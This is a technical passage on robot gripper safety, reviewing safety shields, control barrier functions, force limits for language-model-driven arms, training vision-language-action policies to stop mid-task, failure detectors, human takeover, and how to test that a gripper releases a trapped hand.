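On a real arm with people working beside it, the shield kept 93.7% of the progress the arm made without it, compared with 55.9% for stopping at the last moment. Most factories could accept that loss. It is less clear how much of the gain comes from distinguishing free contacts from clamps. The limits for a blunt tool are the same for both, so the distinction should have made no difference there, yet the table shows a gain of 10 percentage points.

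The researchers also measured the force 100 times as the robot clamped a measuring device, using four tool shapes and settings for five body parts. No measurement exceeded its limit. However, they entered the simulated body part's position by hand, so these measurements tested the energy limits without tracking errors.

### Why the shield does not cover the jaws

SARA shield models the gripper only as a shape on the end of the arm that might hit someone. A designer could in principle model the two jaws as links that can clamp a finger between them, but the energy limits would still not protect the finger. The slow jaw in the earlier example has less than a hundredth of the energy that the strictest limit in the table allows, yet its motor can still crush a finger.

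The shield also treats a fully stopped robot as safe. It limits the force of the impact but not the lasting force of a clamp, which Thumm and colleagues leave to a separate reaction, such as the reflexes described earlier. In their clamping tests, a force sensor on the end of the arm triggered this reaction within 100 milliseconds. The same sensor would barely register a squeeze between the gripper's jaws, because the opposing forces cancel out inside the gripper.

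### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function is a more compact way to alter a policy's commands. The designer defines a safety margin, *h*, that is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the boundary. The safety layer then enforces one inequality:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*γh*

The margin may shrink at a rate at most proportional to its current size. The constant *γ* sets how close the robot may get to the boundary before it has to slow down.

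For example, let *h* be the robot's distance from a person minus the required minimum, and let *γ* be 2 per second. With half a metre to spare, the robot may approach a stationary person at up to 1 m/s. With 10 centimetres to spare, it may approach at up to 0.2 m/s, and at the boundary it may not approach at all. If the policy commands 0.8 m/s with 10 centimetres to spare, the layer replaces that with the closest command that satisfies the inequality, 0.2 m/s.

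Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, applied control barrier functions to speed and separation monitoring, the method in ISO 10218 that keeps a moving robot away from people. Their margin is the smallest distance expected between the robot and the person during emergency braking, minus 25 centimetres. They predict that distance using the person's measured speed and acceleration.

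With their settings, the robot takes 0.15 seconds to react and then slows at 2.5 m/s², so from 1 m/s it needs 0.35 metres and 0.55 seconds to stop. A person approaching at 1.6 m/s would cover 0.88 metres in that time. A conventional monitor always assumes the person is approaching at that speed, so the robot has to start braking 1.48 metres away. If the tracker shows that the person is standing still, the robot can wait until it is 0.60 metres away.

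In simulations lasting just over four hours, the robot completed 41 laps of its task with the conventional monitor. With a simple barrier function it completed 994 laps, but it swerved into the operator's workspace and reached only 63% of its target points. With a version that kept it close to its planned path, the robot completed 789 laps and reached 93% of the points.

The inequality can guarantee safety only if the motors can carry out a command that satisfies it. In a test on a real UR10e, the arm sometimes kept moving towards the person after the margin had become negative, because the person approached too fast for the arm to reverse in time. Parma and colleagues' conclusion that the method mathematically guarantees safety is therefore too strong.

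The computer also failed to find a command within the allotted 2 milliseconds in 0.0004% of control cycles, or about seven times an hour at 500 cycles a second. Repeating the previous command for one cycle is usually harmless, but PL d allows less than one dangerous failure in a million hours, so the designer would have to show that almost none of these delays are dangerous.

*Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) explains that a single barrier function often stops being valid when contact begins, sticks or slides, because the robot's dynamics change abruptly.

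Another problem is that a barrier with a fixed limit on grip force never requires the jaws to let go. Let *h* be a 15 N limit minus the measured force. As the force nears 15 N, the jaws have to close more and more slowly. At 15 N they may not squeeze any harder, but they can hold that force indefinitely and still satisfy the inequality. To make the jaws open, the designer would have to lower the limit to zero when a sensor suggests that a hand is inside, which again requires detecting the hand.

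### Losing track of a hand

The two systems for working near people, SARA shield and the barrier function, both need to track the person. Thumm and colleagues used a motion-tracking system and assumed known bounds on its errors and delays. Parma and colleagues used a camera that locates 18 points on the body, with a radar sensor as a second check. This standard set of points includes the wrists but not the fingers. The length of an adult hand therefore takes up most of the 25-centimetre minimum distance.

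Neither system determines whether a finger is between the jaws, and the closing gripper can hide the finger from the camera. A minimum distance also rules out handovers, since a robot that has to stay 25 centimetres away cannot take a cup from someone's hand. For handovers, the designer has to use limits on contact instead.

If the tracker fails, the layer has to act as if a person could be anywhere. It can slow the robot to 0.25 m/s until tracking returns, but in Thumm's simulations a robot that always kept to that speed made only 38.5% of its normal progress. Even this speed can be too high for a heavy arm or a sharp tool. Operators may also be tempted to bypass a layer that often slows the robot for no visible reason.

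Thumm and colleagues also assume that people do not actively move into a harmful contact, but somebody who trips and falls against the robot may do so.

### When no proposed action is safe

Sometimes the shield rejects everything the policy proposes. Zhong and colleagues then use an ordered ladder of fallbacks:

1. Stop with a braking manoeuvre verified in advance.
2. Reverse briefly to the last state in which a safe action was available.
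3. Ask the planner for more varied proposals over a shorter period.
4. Ask a person to take over remotely.

The robot must always be able to reach the first rung, so the shield rejects any movement from which the robot could not brake in time. The shield also makes seven other checks, which cover collisions with the surroundings and with the robot itself, joint positions, speed and acceleration, balance, terrain and forbidden areas. The shield takes 14 milliseconds, while a whole decision typically takes 590 milliseconds on the robot's own computer. If the learned ranking arrives late, the robot continues with only the planner and the shield.

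Zhong and colleagues ran 600 simulated episodes with each version of the system:

| Version | Task success | Episodes with a collision | Episodes in which the robot got stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 54% | 18% | 12% |
| Policy and shield | 55% | 4% | 17% |
| Policy and learned ranking | 59% | 9% | 10% |
| Policy, ranking and shield | 62% | 3% | 9% |

The shield prevented most collisions but left the robot stuck more often. Adding the ranking made it get stuck less often, probably because the robot chose fewer actions that led to a dead end. Zanella and colleagues note that a robot can satisfy safety limits trivially by staying switched off, so a collision rate means little without figures for progress. The remaining collisions show that the shield depends on the accuracy of its model of the robot and its surroundings. Zhong and colleagues note that the shield does not cover some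 hazards, such as a person who moves into the robot's path after the check.

None of the eight checks concerns grip force, and the ladder could make things worse for someone whose finger is in the jaws. Stopping leaves the jaws closed, and reversing with them closed drags the hand along. Asking for new proposals helps only if one of them opens the gripper, and a remote operator may take too long. For a gripper, the designer should add a rung between stopping and reversing that opens the jaws, or loosens them if the load must not fall. (The next section discusses how to train such a fallback.)

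### A force limit for language-model agents

Some robots now take their commands from a general-purpose AI model that was never trained to control them. In *Contact Harness*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) connected OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to two makes of robot arm. The model received camera images and force readings and sent back short movement commands. In 150 trials covering 15 types of plug, it fully inserted the plug 136 times.

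The model is too slow to control force directly. An insertion took 378 seconds and 23 decisions on average, with about 15 seconds of thinking and observation per decision. A separate program therefore divides each command into small steps and checks the force before each one, every 20 or 50 milliseconds depending on the arm. If the force along one axis exceeds a soft limit, 10 N by default, the program removes the part of the step that would press harder along that axis but still allows movement along the surface or away from it. At a hard limit of 50 N, the program cancels the command and any that follow in the same batch.

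Limits like these make a large difference. When Shan and colleagues simulated insertions without the soft limit and with a stiff arm instead of a compliant one, the sustained force peaked at 76 to 103 N in eight of ten runs. They removed both protections together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

The model can change the soft limit, so it is not an independent safety layer. This flexibility is useful for the task, and the instructions for inserting a plug include raising the limit to 20 or 25 N. But a model that mistakes a hand for a socket could also raise the limit for the hand. The hard limit is closer to an independent safeguard, although it too runs in ordinary software.

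Neither limit frees a trapped hand. Below the soft limit, the arm can keep pressing on the hand until the model's next decision, which may be 15 seconds away. Reaching the hard limit cancels further commands but does not move the arm away. Both limits rely on force measured at the arm, and the gripper command sets only how far the jaws open, so the jaws could squeeze a finger with far more than 10 N without triggering either limit.

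### A hardware cap on grip force

The designer can cover this gap by making the gripper physically unable to squeeze hard. A weak motor or a slipping clutch would do this, and a gripper that runs on compressed air can use a mechanical pressure regulator. At 1 bar, a piston with an area of 1.5 cm² produces about 15 N. If each jaw has its own piston and presses directly, no command from the policy can make it press harder than that.

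Like the 15 N spring described earlier, a 15 N cap allows enough force to hold a half-kilogram bottle, and it is about a ninth of the clamping limit for a hand. The cap is always active, so it protects people even when the tracker fails, the policy crashes or the camera cannot see the finger.

It also limits how hard the arm can pull on a trapped hand. Two jaws that each press with force *F* can drag a finger by friction with a force of at most 2*μF*. If the coefficient of friction is 0.5, a finger slips out of a 15 N grip at a pull of 15 N, which most adults could manage themselves, while a 100 N grip holds until the pull reaches 100 N. The calculation fails if a ring or a swollen knuckle catches on the jaws, so the shape of the jaws matters too.

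A cap on grip force makes the rest of the safety system easier to design. Because a weaker squeeze does less harm, the gripper can wait for stronger evidence of a hand before it lets go. Less severe injuries could also justify a lower performance level for the release function, much as the 2025 standard sets lower requirements for very weak robots.

The main drawback is that the gripper can lift less. A 15 N cap is enough for the bottle but far too low for a 10-kilogram casting. A robot that handles both could change grippers or have a second, higher force setting. But if the policy can select the higher setting, the cap has the same weakness as the soft limit in *Contact Harness*, so the switch between settings has to be a safety function itself.

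Nor does a cap remove the need for a release, because even a weak squeeze can injure a finger if it lasts long enough.

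## Interrupting a learned policy in the middle of a task

A weak grip gives the robot more time to let go, but something still has to interrupt the policy. One option is to train the policy itself to stop. Researchers usually test such training by checking whether a robot at rest starts a forbidden task. A policy that reliably passes this test may still be unable to stop a task already under way, which it would need to do when somebody's hand is in the gripper.

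### Taking over halfway

*Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the VLA OpenVLA-OFT in LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks for a robot arm. The original policy began a task, such as putting a wine bottle on a rack. A second policy, trained not to do that task, then took control. Early takeovers came ten control steps after the first command to close the gripper, and mid-task takeovers halfway between that point and the end of the task.

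Several policies that avoided the forbidden task from a normal start finished it after a takeover. One, trained with a method called NPO-RT, reached the forbidden goal in 1.5% of normal starts but 31.9% of takeovers. Another, trained to return the arm to its home position, never turned on a stove from a normal start but did so in 97.5% of early takeovers and in every mid-task takeover.

The training examples explain much of this. Liu and colleagues trained a policy to hold still using only moments before the gripper first closed. The policy avoided the task when it ran from the start, but when it took over partway through, it completed the task 100% of the time in one group of tasks and 98.7% in another. When they spread the same number of examples over the whole task, those rates fell to 0.6% in both groups. The training examples therefore need to include the states in which the policy may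 have to stop.

Removing the instruction may not stop a robot either. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave six policies an empty instruction in LIBERO. All six started moving in every episode, and five completed some task in 30.5% to 94% of episodes. Adding the sentence "if no task is given do not move" stopped none of them. These episodes all began with the robot at rest, but they suggest that an operator who needs to interrupt a grasp should not rely on removing the instruction.

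### An unfinished task can still do harm

The policy that returned the arm home dropped the bottle in 65% of mid-task takeovers, possibly because some of its training examples opened the gripper. It never put the bottle on the rack, so it would get a perfect score if it were judged only by how rarely it finished the task.

Liu and colleagues therefore counted physical incidents, mainly drops and falls, as well as completed tasks. They compared their own method, State-Aware Fallback Imitation (SAFI), with six others. These are averages over three groups of LIBERO tasks:

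| Training method | Forbidden goal, normal start | Forbidden goal, after takeover | Incidents after takeover | Success at other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 98.1% | 99.7% | 12.1% | 95.9% |
| Gradient ascent (move away from the demonstrated actions) | 1.1% | 12.2% | 16.3% | 0% |
| GradDiff (the same, while practising other tasks) | 0% | 11.7% | 27.5% | 40.4% |
| NPO-RT (treat the demonstrations as bad examples, while practising other tasks) | 1.5% | 31.9% | 19.9% | 95.9% |
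| RMU (scramble the model's internal representation of the task) | 39.9% | 50.6% | 14.4% | 97.5% |
| Refusal training (return the arm home) | 0.2% | 11.6% | 4.1% | 87.8% |
| VLA-Forget (edit selected parts of the model) | 0.4% | 30.9% | 20.3% | 72.9% |
| SAFI (hold still) | 0% | 1.3% | 0% | 94.6% |

Training a policy away from an action is not enough. Gradient ascent does this without supplying an alternative, and in every takeover the resulting policy sent the arm commands at the limit of what its controller accepts. The incident figures need careful interpretation because they include releases that were part of the task. In one group of tasks, all the original policy's incidents came from runs in which it successfully put an item in a basket.

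### Training the policy to hold still

SAFI starts from demonstrations of the forbidden task. It keeps the camera images and the instruction but replaces the actions. The policy predicts eight actions at a time, each with an arm command and a gripper command. For all eight, the new target is

arm command = no movement

gripper command = *g*₁

where *g*₁ is the first gripper command in the original chunk. If the gripper was open at that point in the demonstration, the target keeps it open, and if it was closed, the target keeps it closed.

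The model outputs each command on a scale from about −1 to 1 that covers the command's usual range, so an output of zero may not mean "no movement". If the usual range is −0.6 to 0.9, no movement corresponds to 2 × 0.6 / 1.5 − 1 = −0.2, and an output of zero would command a movement of 0.15. A designer who filled the targets with zeros would therefore train the arm to drift.

The model then learns from two sets of examples at once by minimizing

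*L* = average |prediction − holding target| + average |prediction − demonstrated action|

The first average covers the forbidden task, and the second covers the tasks the robot should still do. Without the first average, the policy reached the forbidden goal in nearly every takeover, and without the second, it failed at all the other tasks.

With both terms, SAFI cut the rate of reaching the forbidden goal from 99.7% to 1.3%, with no recorded drops or falls. Compared with the original policy, success at the permitted tasks fell from 99.2% to 96.9% in one group and from 94.2% to 93.1% in another. These results come from one model in simulation, with a single training run for each forbidden task.

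The learned hold was also less steady than the zero incidents suggest. In one task, the robot was supposed to leave a bowl off a plate, but the bowl ended up on it in 27.5% of mid-task takeovers. When Liu and colleagues doubled the observation time to 440 actions, this rose to 37.5%, and the gripper was still touching the bowl at the end of only 32.5% of runs. In at least 30% of runs, therefore, the gripper had lost contact with the bowl without putting it on the plate. None of these runs counted as a drop, because a drop required the bowl to fall more than 10 centimetres and touch neither the gripper nor its goal.

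A simple script that commanded no movement kept hold of the bowl every time. SAFI's advantage is that it needs no outside signal, because the policy keeps the robot still whenever the instruction names a forbidden task. If a sensor or a person can trigger the interruption, an ordinary controller should hold the object.

### The same target with a hand in the gripper

Suppose the gripper has closed on a worker's hand when the policy is interrupted. The gripper is closed at this stage of the demonstrations, so *g*₁ is "closed" and the target repeats it eight times. The next chunk does the same. The arm no longer lifts or drags the hand, but the jaws keep squeezing it for as long as the policy runs.

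If the jaws are still moving, the target can even cause the injury. The gripper command has only two values, so "closed" means "keep closing" until something blocks the jaws. An interruption just before the jaws reached a finger would stop the arm but let the jaws close on the finger. To hold the gripper still, the target would have to use the jaws' measured position.

The trapped hand would look like an excellent result by the experiment's measures, because the task is unfinished, nothing has fallen, the gripper has kept contact and its contents have hardly moved.

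Liu and colleagues do not propose holding still in such cases. Before training, they run the hold-still script from the takeover states, and they use SAFI only for tasks in which the script prevents the forbidden outcome without causing an incident. A trapped hand would fail this check if continued squeezing counted as an incident, but their list of incidents covers only objects, so a designer who borrows the method has to add harm to people. They acknowledge that an unstable object or contact that has already begun may need a controlled movement, such as putting the object down or withdrawing, and leave this to future work.

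Jang and colleagues tested a safeguard that compares the actions a policy proposes with and without its instruction. If the actions are nearly the same, the safeguard keeps the arm still and the gripper open for the whole episode. This is harmless at the start of a task, when the gripper is empty. In the middle of a task, opening the gripper would free a trapped hand, but it would also drop a casting.

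### Teaching a policy when to release

A release-aware target would keep SAFI's arm command and change the gripper command to

open, if *p* > *D* / (*H* + *D*); otherwise *g*₁

using the release-or-hold rule from earlier, in which *p* is the probability that a person is in the grip. To estimate *p*, the policy needs the measured width of the jaws and the force on them, since the last gripper command is "closed" for a hand and a cup alike. The designer can take *H* and *D* from the risk assessment. The policy also needs some memory of having released, or it may mistake the hand for a part again and close the jaws a second time.

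SAFI measures error as average absolute error, which causes a further problem. When identical inputs have different targets, predicting the median target minimizes this error, and with two possible commands the median is the more common one. If 5% of the examples that look alike show a hand and 95% show a part, the policy learns to stay closed, even though a 5% chance of a hand is well above the 2% threshold in the earlier example.

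The designer can correct this by giving the hand examples more weight. With a weight of *w*, the policy switches to "open" when *p* × *w* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 1 / (1 + *w*). This cutoff equals the release threshold when *w* = *H* / *D*, which is 50 in that example. This weight is correct only if hands are as common among the training examples as in real use, so a designer who adds trials with a dummy hand must lower the weight to compensate.

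### Failure detectors

Researchers have developed detectors that predict when a learned policy is about to fail, which can serve as an outside trigger for interrupting it. Much of this work builds on *SAFE* (2025), which gives each moment a failure score and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. The threshold is based on successful runs and is meant to keep false alarms below a chosen rate. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) explains that this limit holds only if new runs are statistically like the ones used to set the threshold.

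*Progress Probes $P^2$* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler signal. It uses the VLA's internal activations, the numbers the VLA computes while choosing an action, to estimate how much of the task remains. It then subtracts the share that should remain by that time to get a score, and a high enough score triggers the alarm. For example, if successful runs average 20 seconds, 40% of the task should remain after 12 seconds, so an estimate of 70% gives a score of 0.3.

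They compared this probe with two versions of SAFE and with Robometer, a much larger model that judges progress from video. With false alarms in 5% of successful simulated runs, the detectors had caught these shares of the failures at each point in the run:

| Detector | 25% of the run | 50% | 75% | End | Average point of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | 0% | 19% | 54% | 64% | 60% |
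| SAFE without memory | 0% | 8% | 41% | 77% | 75% |
| SAFE with memory | 11% | 37% | 59% | 72% | 53% |
| Robometer, after extra training | 0% | 34% | 62% | 72% | 56% |

These alarms come too late and miss too many failures to protect a finger. At least 23% of failures never triggered an alarm, and for the rest, the alarm came on average more than halfway through the run. A robot usually closes its gripper well before the end of a task, so many alarms would come after the gripper had closed.

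In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on the lead-up to failures and set its threshold to limit both false alarms and missed warnings. They counted an alarm only if it came no later than the moment the failure became apparent. On unfamiliar tasks with a real robot, the detector caught an average of 25.8% of failures in time across false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%, compared with about 20% for random alarms. On familiar tasks, it caught 47.6%.

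In simulation tests targeting particular error rates, the method found no acceptable threshold in 4 to 7 of 14 runs, which is better than giving a false assurance. When it did find one, false alarms stayed within the limit on unfamiliar tasks in 40% to 86% of runs, compared with at most 21% for older methods. *SAFECAST* (2026) also addresses changes in images and instructions after the threshold has been set.

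Podolinsky and colleagues also use Bayes' rule to work out what an alarm means. If a share *f* of runs fail, and the detector flags a share *t* of the failures and a share *a* of the successes, the probability that an alarm is real is

*f* × *t* / (*f* × *t* + (1 − *f*) × *a*)

Suppose a hand gets caught in one run in 1,000, and the detector flags 80% of those runs and 5% of the others. The probability that an alarm involves a hand is 0.0008 / (0.0008 + 0.04995), or about 1.6%, which is just below the 2% at which the gripper in the earlier example should open. A robot making 1,000 picks a day would also have about 50 false alarms. An alarm is therefore a good reason to stop the arm and check the jaws' width and force, but not to drop the load immediately.

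The 80% is generous, because these detectors flag tasks that are going wrong, and a robot that lifts a finger as if it were a part may appear to be making normal progress. Small visual changes are also easy to miss. When a real robot poured coffee beans, Bhardwaj and colleagues' probe scored 0.26 at telling failing moments from successful ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. They suggest that spilled beans may change the activations too little for the probe to detect. However, there were only 20 trials, and another test on the same task gave 0.84.

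A frozen robot might be easier to recognize. In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) found that some failing policies settle into a nearly fixed pose and command almost no movement. A robot whose gripper is stuck on a hand might do the same. This kind of failure was common with the policy OpenVLA, but on new tasks their detector was barely better than chance at telling OpenVLA's failed runs from its successful ones. A fallback that deliberately holds the robot still also looks much like this failure, so the detector needs a signal that the fallback is running.

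### Clearing out old commands

After an alarm, commands from before the interruption can keep the jaws closed. Some robots smooth their movements by averaging overlapping predictions, as Gao and colleagues describe. Suppose a policy predicts eight actions at a time, makes a new prediction at every step, and averages the gripper commands with equal weight. When it first predicts "open", the average still includes seven older "closed" predictions. "Open" predictions become the majority only at the fifth one, about a quarter of a second after the first at 15 steps a second. If the policy predicts 50 actions at a time, the delay is about 1.7 seconds.

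Smoothing is useful for ordinary movement, but an interruption should bypass it. The software in *HELP* (2026), a system for training fleets of robots with human help, immediately discards old actions when a takeover signal arrives. A designer should do the same for automatic releases and cancel any "close" command that the gripper's driver has stored.

### Passing control to another policy

In learned recovery, a policy tries to rescue the task instead of just stopping. *AEGIS* (Chen, 2026) used a small policy for routine work and a probe that called in a stronger policy when failure seemed likely. The small policy failed in 646 of 700 simulated runs. AEGIS recovered 10.1% of these failures, compared with 4.6% when the same amount of help came without regard to the probe and 5.1% when it came at random. Using the probe to time the help therefore roughly doubled recoveries, but about nine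 in ten failures remained.

Chen also blocked any switch in the first fifth of a run, to avoid disrupting runs that would have succeeded. The concern is reasonable, because in work on language models that Chen cites, a very accurate failure predictor lowered task success by 26 percentage points when its interventions made good runs fail. But a hand can also get caught this early, so a release should have no such waiting period.

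The larger problem is that recovery aims to complete the task. A stronger policy that takes over while a hand is in the gripper is in much the same situation as the policies in Liu's takeover test, except that nobody has trained it to leave the task unfinished. AEGIS also switches policies only when the current chunk ends.

A separate recovery policy with a different goal would work better when a hand is trapped. Recovery RL uses one policy to pursue the task and another that takes over when the predicted risk is high. For a gripper, the second policy could learn to reduce the force on whatever is in the jaws. It would still need a simpler fallback in case it failed, as in the ladder described in the previous section.

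### Passing control to a person

A human supervisor may recognize a trapped hand that every detector has missed, but people react late. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) studied these delays in simulations of driving and of a humanoid. Some delays arose without prompting, when supervisors failed to react in time or saw a mistake developing and waited to see whether the policy would correct it. Supervisors sometimes took control too late to prevent a crash. Zhu and colleagues also expect supervisors to wait longer as a policy improves and they trust it more.

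A remote operator is slower still. If it takes 1.5 seconds to notice the problem and react, 0.2 seconds for signals to cross the network, 0.5 seconds to connect the controls and 0.2 seconds for the jaws to open, the hand stays trapped for 2.4 seconds. The reflexes described earlier ended contacts in about 0.13 seconds. The operator may also fail to see the problem, because *TEAR* (2026) notes that delays and lost data affect what operators see as well as the commands they send.

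Switching from the learned policy to a human operator can itself tighten the robot's grip. If the operator controls the robot hand with a glove or hand tracking, their fingers will rarely be in the same position as the robot's, so a direct switch can make the robot's fingers jump. *Hand-in-the-Loop* (2026) offers a smoother way to take over, which cut failed grasps by 87.5% compared with ordinary remote control in a task of picking up parts. For a rescue, a single "open" command that ignores the operator's hand position would be safer.

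HELP gives staff on the floor a portable keyboard that can force any robot into its takeover state. Someone standing next to the robot can see a trapped hand and react without waiting for a remote video feed. But the robot then stands by until the remote operator's headset synchronizes, so the designer has to specify what the gripper does in the meantime.

Late interventions also make poor training data. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a robot that veers off course until a supervisor steps in just before it hits a tree. The robot learns to avoid trees but may not learn to stay on course. If operators open the gripper only after somebody shouts, the policy may learn to release a hand after squeezing it for several seconds. Zhu and colleagues' method uses the timing of each intervention and the supervisor's own estimate of the delay to work out which earlier actions were mistakes, and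 it reduced crashes in simulation.

Gao and colleagues list failed transfers of control among the hazards of robot operation, and stress that local emergency responses must still work when the network connection fails. A remote operator can therefore supplement, but not replace, a release on the robot itself.

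## Testing release and judging whether a robot complies

An integrator who gives a robot a way to let go still has to show that the release works on the finished machine. The established tests measure how hard a robot presses on a person but not how quickly or reliably it lets go, so the integrator has to add a test for that.

### Measuring the squeeze

The closest published test is *Test Gripper for Limiting Physical Interaction Energy* (2021), a free protocol from COVR, a European project on robot safety. It simulates an accident in which an operator reaches into a closing gripper to straighten an object, and a jaw traps their hand against the object.

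The tester places an instrument in the gripper where the hand would be. The instrument has a movable plate that pushes on a spring, with a force sensor behind it. For a hand, the spring's stiffness is 75 newtons per millimetre, as in the earlier collision model. The instrument's mount must be 20 times as stiff as the spring, so that the mount does not absorb part of the squeeze. The sensor takes at least 2,000 readings a second, twice the minimum in DGUV's guide. If the jaws have room for a soft pad, the tester can add a pressure-sensitive foil on top of the pad.

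The gripper warms up for an hour with its final program installed. The tester then starts recording, closes the jaws on the instrument and repeats the test at least twice. The tester splits the readings at half a second, as described earlier, and compares the highest in each part with its limit. These are COVR's sample results beside the limits for the back of the hand:

| Measurement | Three tests | Highest | Limit |
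|---|---|---|---|
| Force in the first 500 ms | 54, 55 and 53 N | 55 N | 280 N |
| Force after 500 ms | 41, 38 and 43 N | 43 N | 140 N |
| Pressure in the first 500 ms | 102, 109 and 90 N/cm² | 109 N/cm² | 380 N/cm² |
| Pressure after 500 ms | 97, 93 and 94 N/cm² | 97 N/cm² | 190 N/cm² |

Each combination of workpiece, starting position, gripper setting and contact point is a separate test case. With one gripper setting, five workpieces, three starting positions and two contact points make 30 cases, or 90 closures at three per case. A household robot with a learned policy may pick up almost anything, so its tester cannot list every case and has to look for the worst ones, such as the sharpest object the gripper can hold. Like DGUV's guide, the protocol requires worst-case settings if the gripper has no safety-rated limits.

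ISO has since published ISO/PAS 5672 (2023), a specification on measuring forces and pressures in contacts between people and robots. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 also has an annex on validating collaborative applications that use power and force limiting. ISO labels this annex informative, like the one that lists the force limits. The COVR protocol is older than both documents and was still open for comment when it was published. An assessor should therefore follow the newer documents where they differ from the protocol, but can still use its arrangement for fitting an instrument between narrow jaws.

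### Building a release test

After saving the data, the COVR tester opens the jaws under manual control. A gripper that cannot open by itself would therefore pass if it squeezed gently enough. The protocol also omits pressing a stop button, cutting the power and checking what happens to a load.

The same instrument can measure release if the tester leaves it recording. Once the jaws have closed and the force has settled, the tester triggers a stop or a fault and notes the time. The recording shows how long the force takes to disappear and how much remains after, say, one second.

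The tester also has to measure how far the jaws open. The instrument's spring has a stiffness of 75 N/mm, so a force of 43 N compresses it by only 0.57 mm. Jaws that back off by that much would bring the reading to zero, but a swollen finger could still be stuck. Recording for another ten seconds would show whether the jaws close again.

The release test should cover at least these events:

- **Unexpected contact.** The robot has to detect the dummy finger by itself.
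- **A pressed emergency stop.** The tester also resets the button afterwards, to check that the jaws do not start closing again.
- **Lost power.** The tester cuts the power and later restores it, because some grippers move their fingers to calibrate themselves when they restart.
- **A lost network.** The tester disconnects the gripper from its controller and, in a separate trial, the robot from any remote computer that runs its policy.
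- **A crashed policy.** The tester shuts the policy down in some trials. In others, the tester freezes it so that the software keeps sending its last command.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, supports several of these checks. Its rule on lost power and network connections also applies when the power or connection returns, and resetting an emergency stop must not restart the machine. Manufacturers must also enable users to test the safety functions, where applicable, and supply any special equipment needed. For a gripper, this could include a dummy finger and written instructions for the release test.

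The tester should trigger each event at several stages of the task, including while the jaws are closing and during the lift, because policies that stay still from a normal start may fail to stop halfway through. The COVR instrument is unsuitable for the lift because its rigid mount would hold the arm back. It also looks nothing like a hand to a camera. For these trials, the tester needs a realistic dummy hand with a force sensor inside and a mount that releases before the arm damages anything.

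The tester then repeats the events with an ordinary load in the jaws and counts how often the gripper drops it. Without this test, a gripper that opened at the slightest disturbance would get a perfect score. Some trials should put a finger and a load in the jaws together, since a release that frees the finger may drop the load on the rest of the hand.

The table below uses entirely invented figures to illustrate tests of the gripper that picks small parts from a shared bench, with its force capped at 15 N. For each event, the tester ran 20 trials with a dummy finger and 20 with a part. To pass, the jaws had to release the finger within half a second, open by at least 30 millimetres and stay open for ten seconds. After a power cut, a person had to be able to free the dummy finger with one hand within five seconds.

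| Event | Slowest release | Highest force after 1 s | Parts dropped | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected contact | 0.24 s | 0 N | 1 of 20 | Pass |
| Emergency stop | 0.31 s | 0 N | 20 of 20, as designed | Pass |
| Lost network | 0.48 s | 0 N | 20 of 20, as designed | Pass |
| Policy shut down | 0.45 s | 0 N | 20 of 20, as designed | Pass |
| Policy frozen, still sending "close" | None | 14 N | 0 of 20 | Fail |
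| Lost power | 1.9 s, by hand | 15 N | 0 of 20 | Pass |

The frozen policy would easily pass a force test, since 14 N is a tenth of the clamping limit. It fails here because the gripper's software opens the jaws only when commands stop arriving. The integrator could correct this by having the gripper check that each command is based on a new camera image. The single drop in the first row was a false alarm. One drop in 20 is harmless when the part is above a bench but might still be too many for a production line. If the load were a casting above a walkway, the three failures in which the gripper dropped it every time would be dangerous.

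### How many trials are enough

Three repeats are reasonable for a force measurement, because the readings from one gripper are usually close together. They provide very little evidence about whether a release will work next time. If release fails with probability *q* in each trial, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *q*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *q* at which this chance falls to 5%:

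(1 − *q*)^*n* = 0.05, so *q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

When *n* is large, this is approximately 3/*n*. A tester who sees no failures can therefore claim the following:

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single failure in 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6%. Even 1% may be too high for a release that people depend on. In the earlier example, a robot made 1,000 picks a day and caught a hand once a day. If 1% of releases failed, somebody would need the manual release about once every 100 days.

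The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, which is doubtful for a learned policy. If the tester puts the same dummy in the same place under the same lights, the policy receives almost the same images each time and will probably respond the same way, so three hundred trials may provide little more information than one.

Statisticians have a rough correction for this. Suppose the tester uses several different set-ups, with *m* trials in each, and the results within a set-up have a correlation of *ρ*. The number of independent trials that would be equally informative is

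*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

With 15 set-ups of 20 trials each and a correlation of 0.5 between trials in the same set-up, the 300 trials give only as much information as about 29 independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1% to about 10%. The tester cannot estimate the correlation from a run without failures, because every result is the same. Varying the conditions is therefore better than repeating them. The tester can change the size and position of the dummy hand, add gloves and sleeves, alter the lighting, and use several grippers with different amounts of wear. The test report should give the number of different set-ups as well as the number of trials.

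### When the policy changes

COVR warns users not to change a robot's program after the robot has passed its test, and recommends locking the controller, because the safety settings are often part of the program. DGUV lists a program change as one reason to measure forces again. These rules suit a robot that repeats the same movements until somebody edits its program.

A manufacturer may retrain a learned policy every month, and an operator may give it a new instruction every few minutes. Even an unchanged policy produces new movements when the objects on the bench change. Repeating every test after every change would be impractical and would still miss most of the movements the robot will make.

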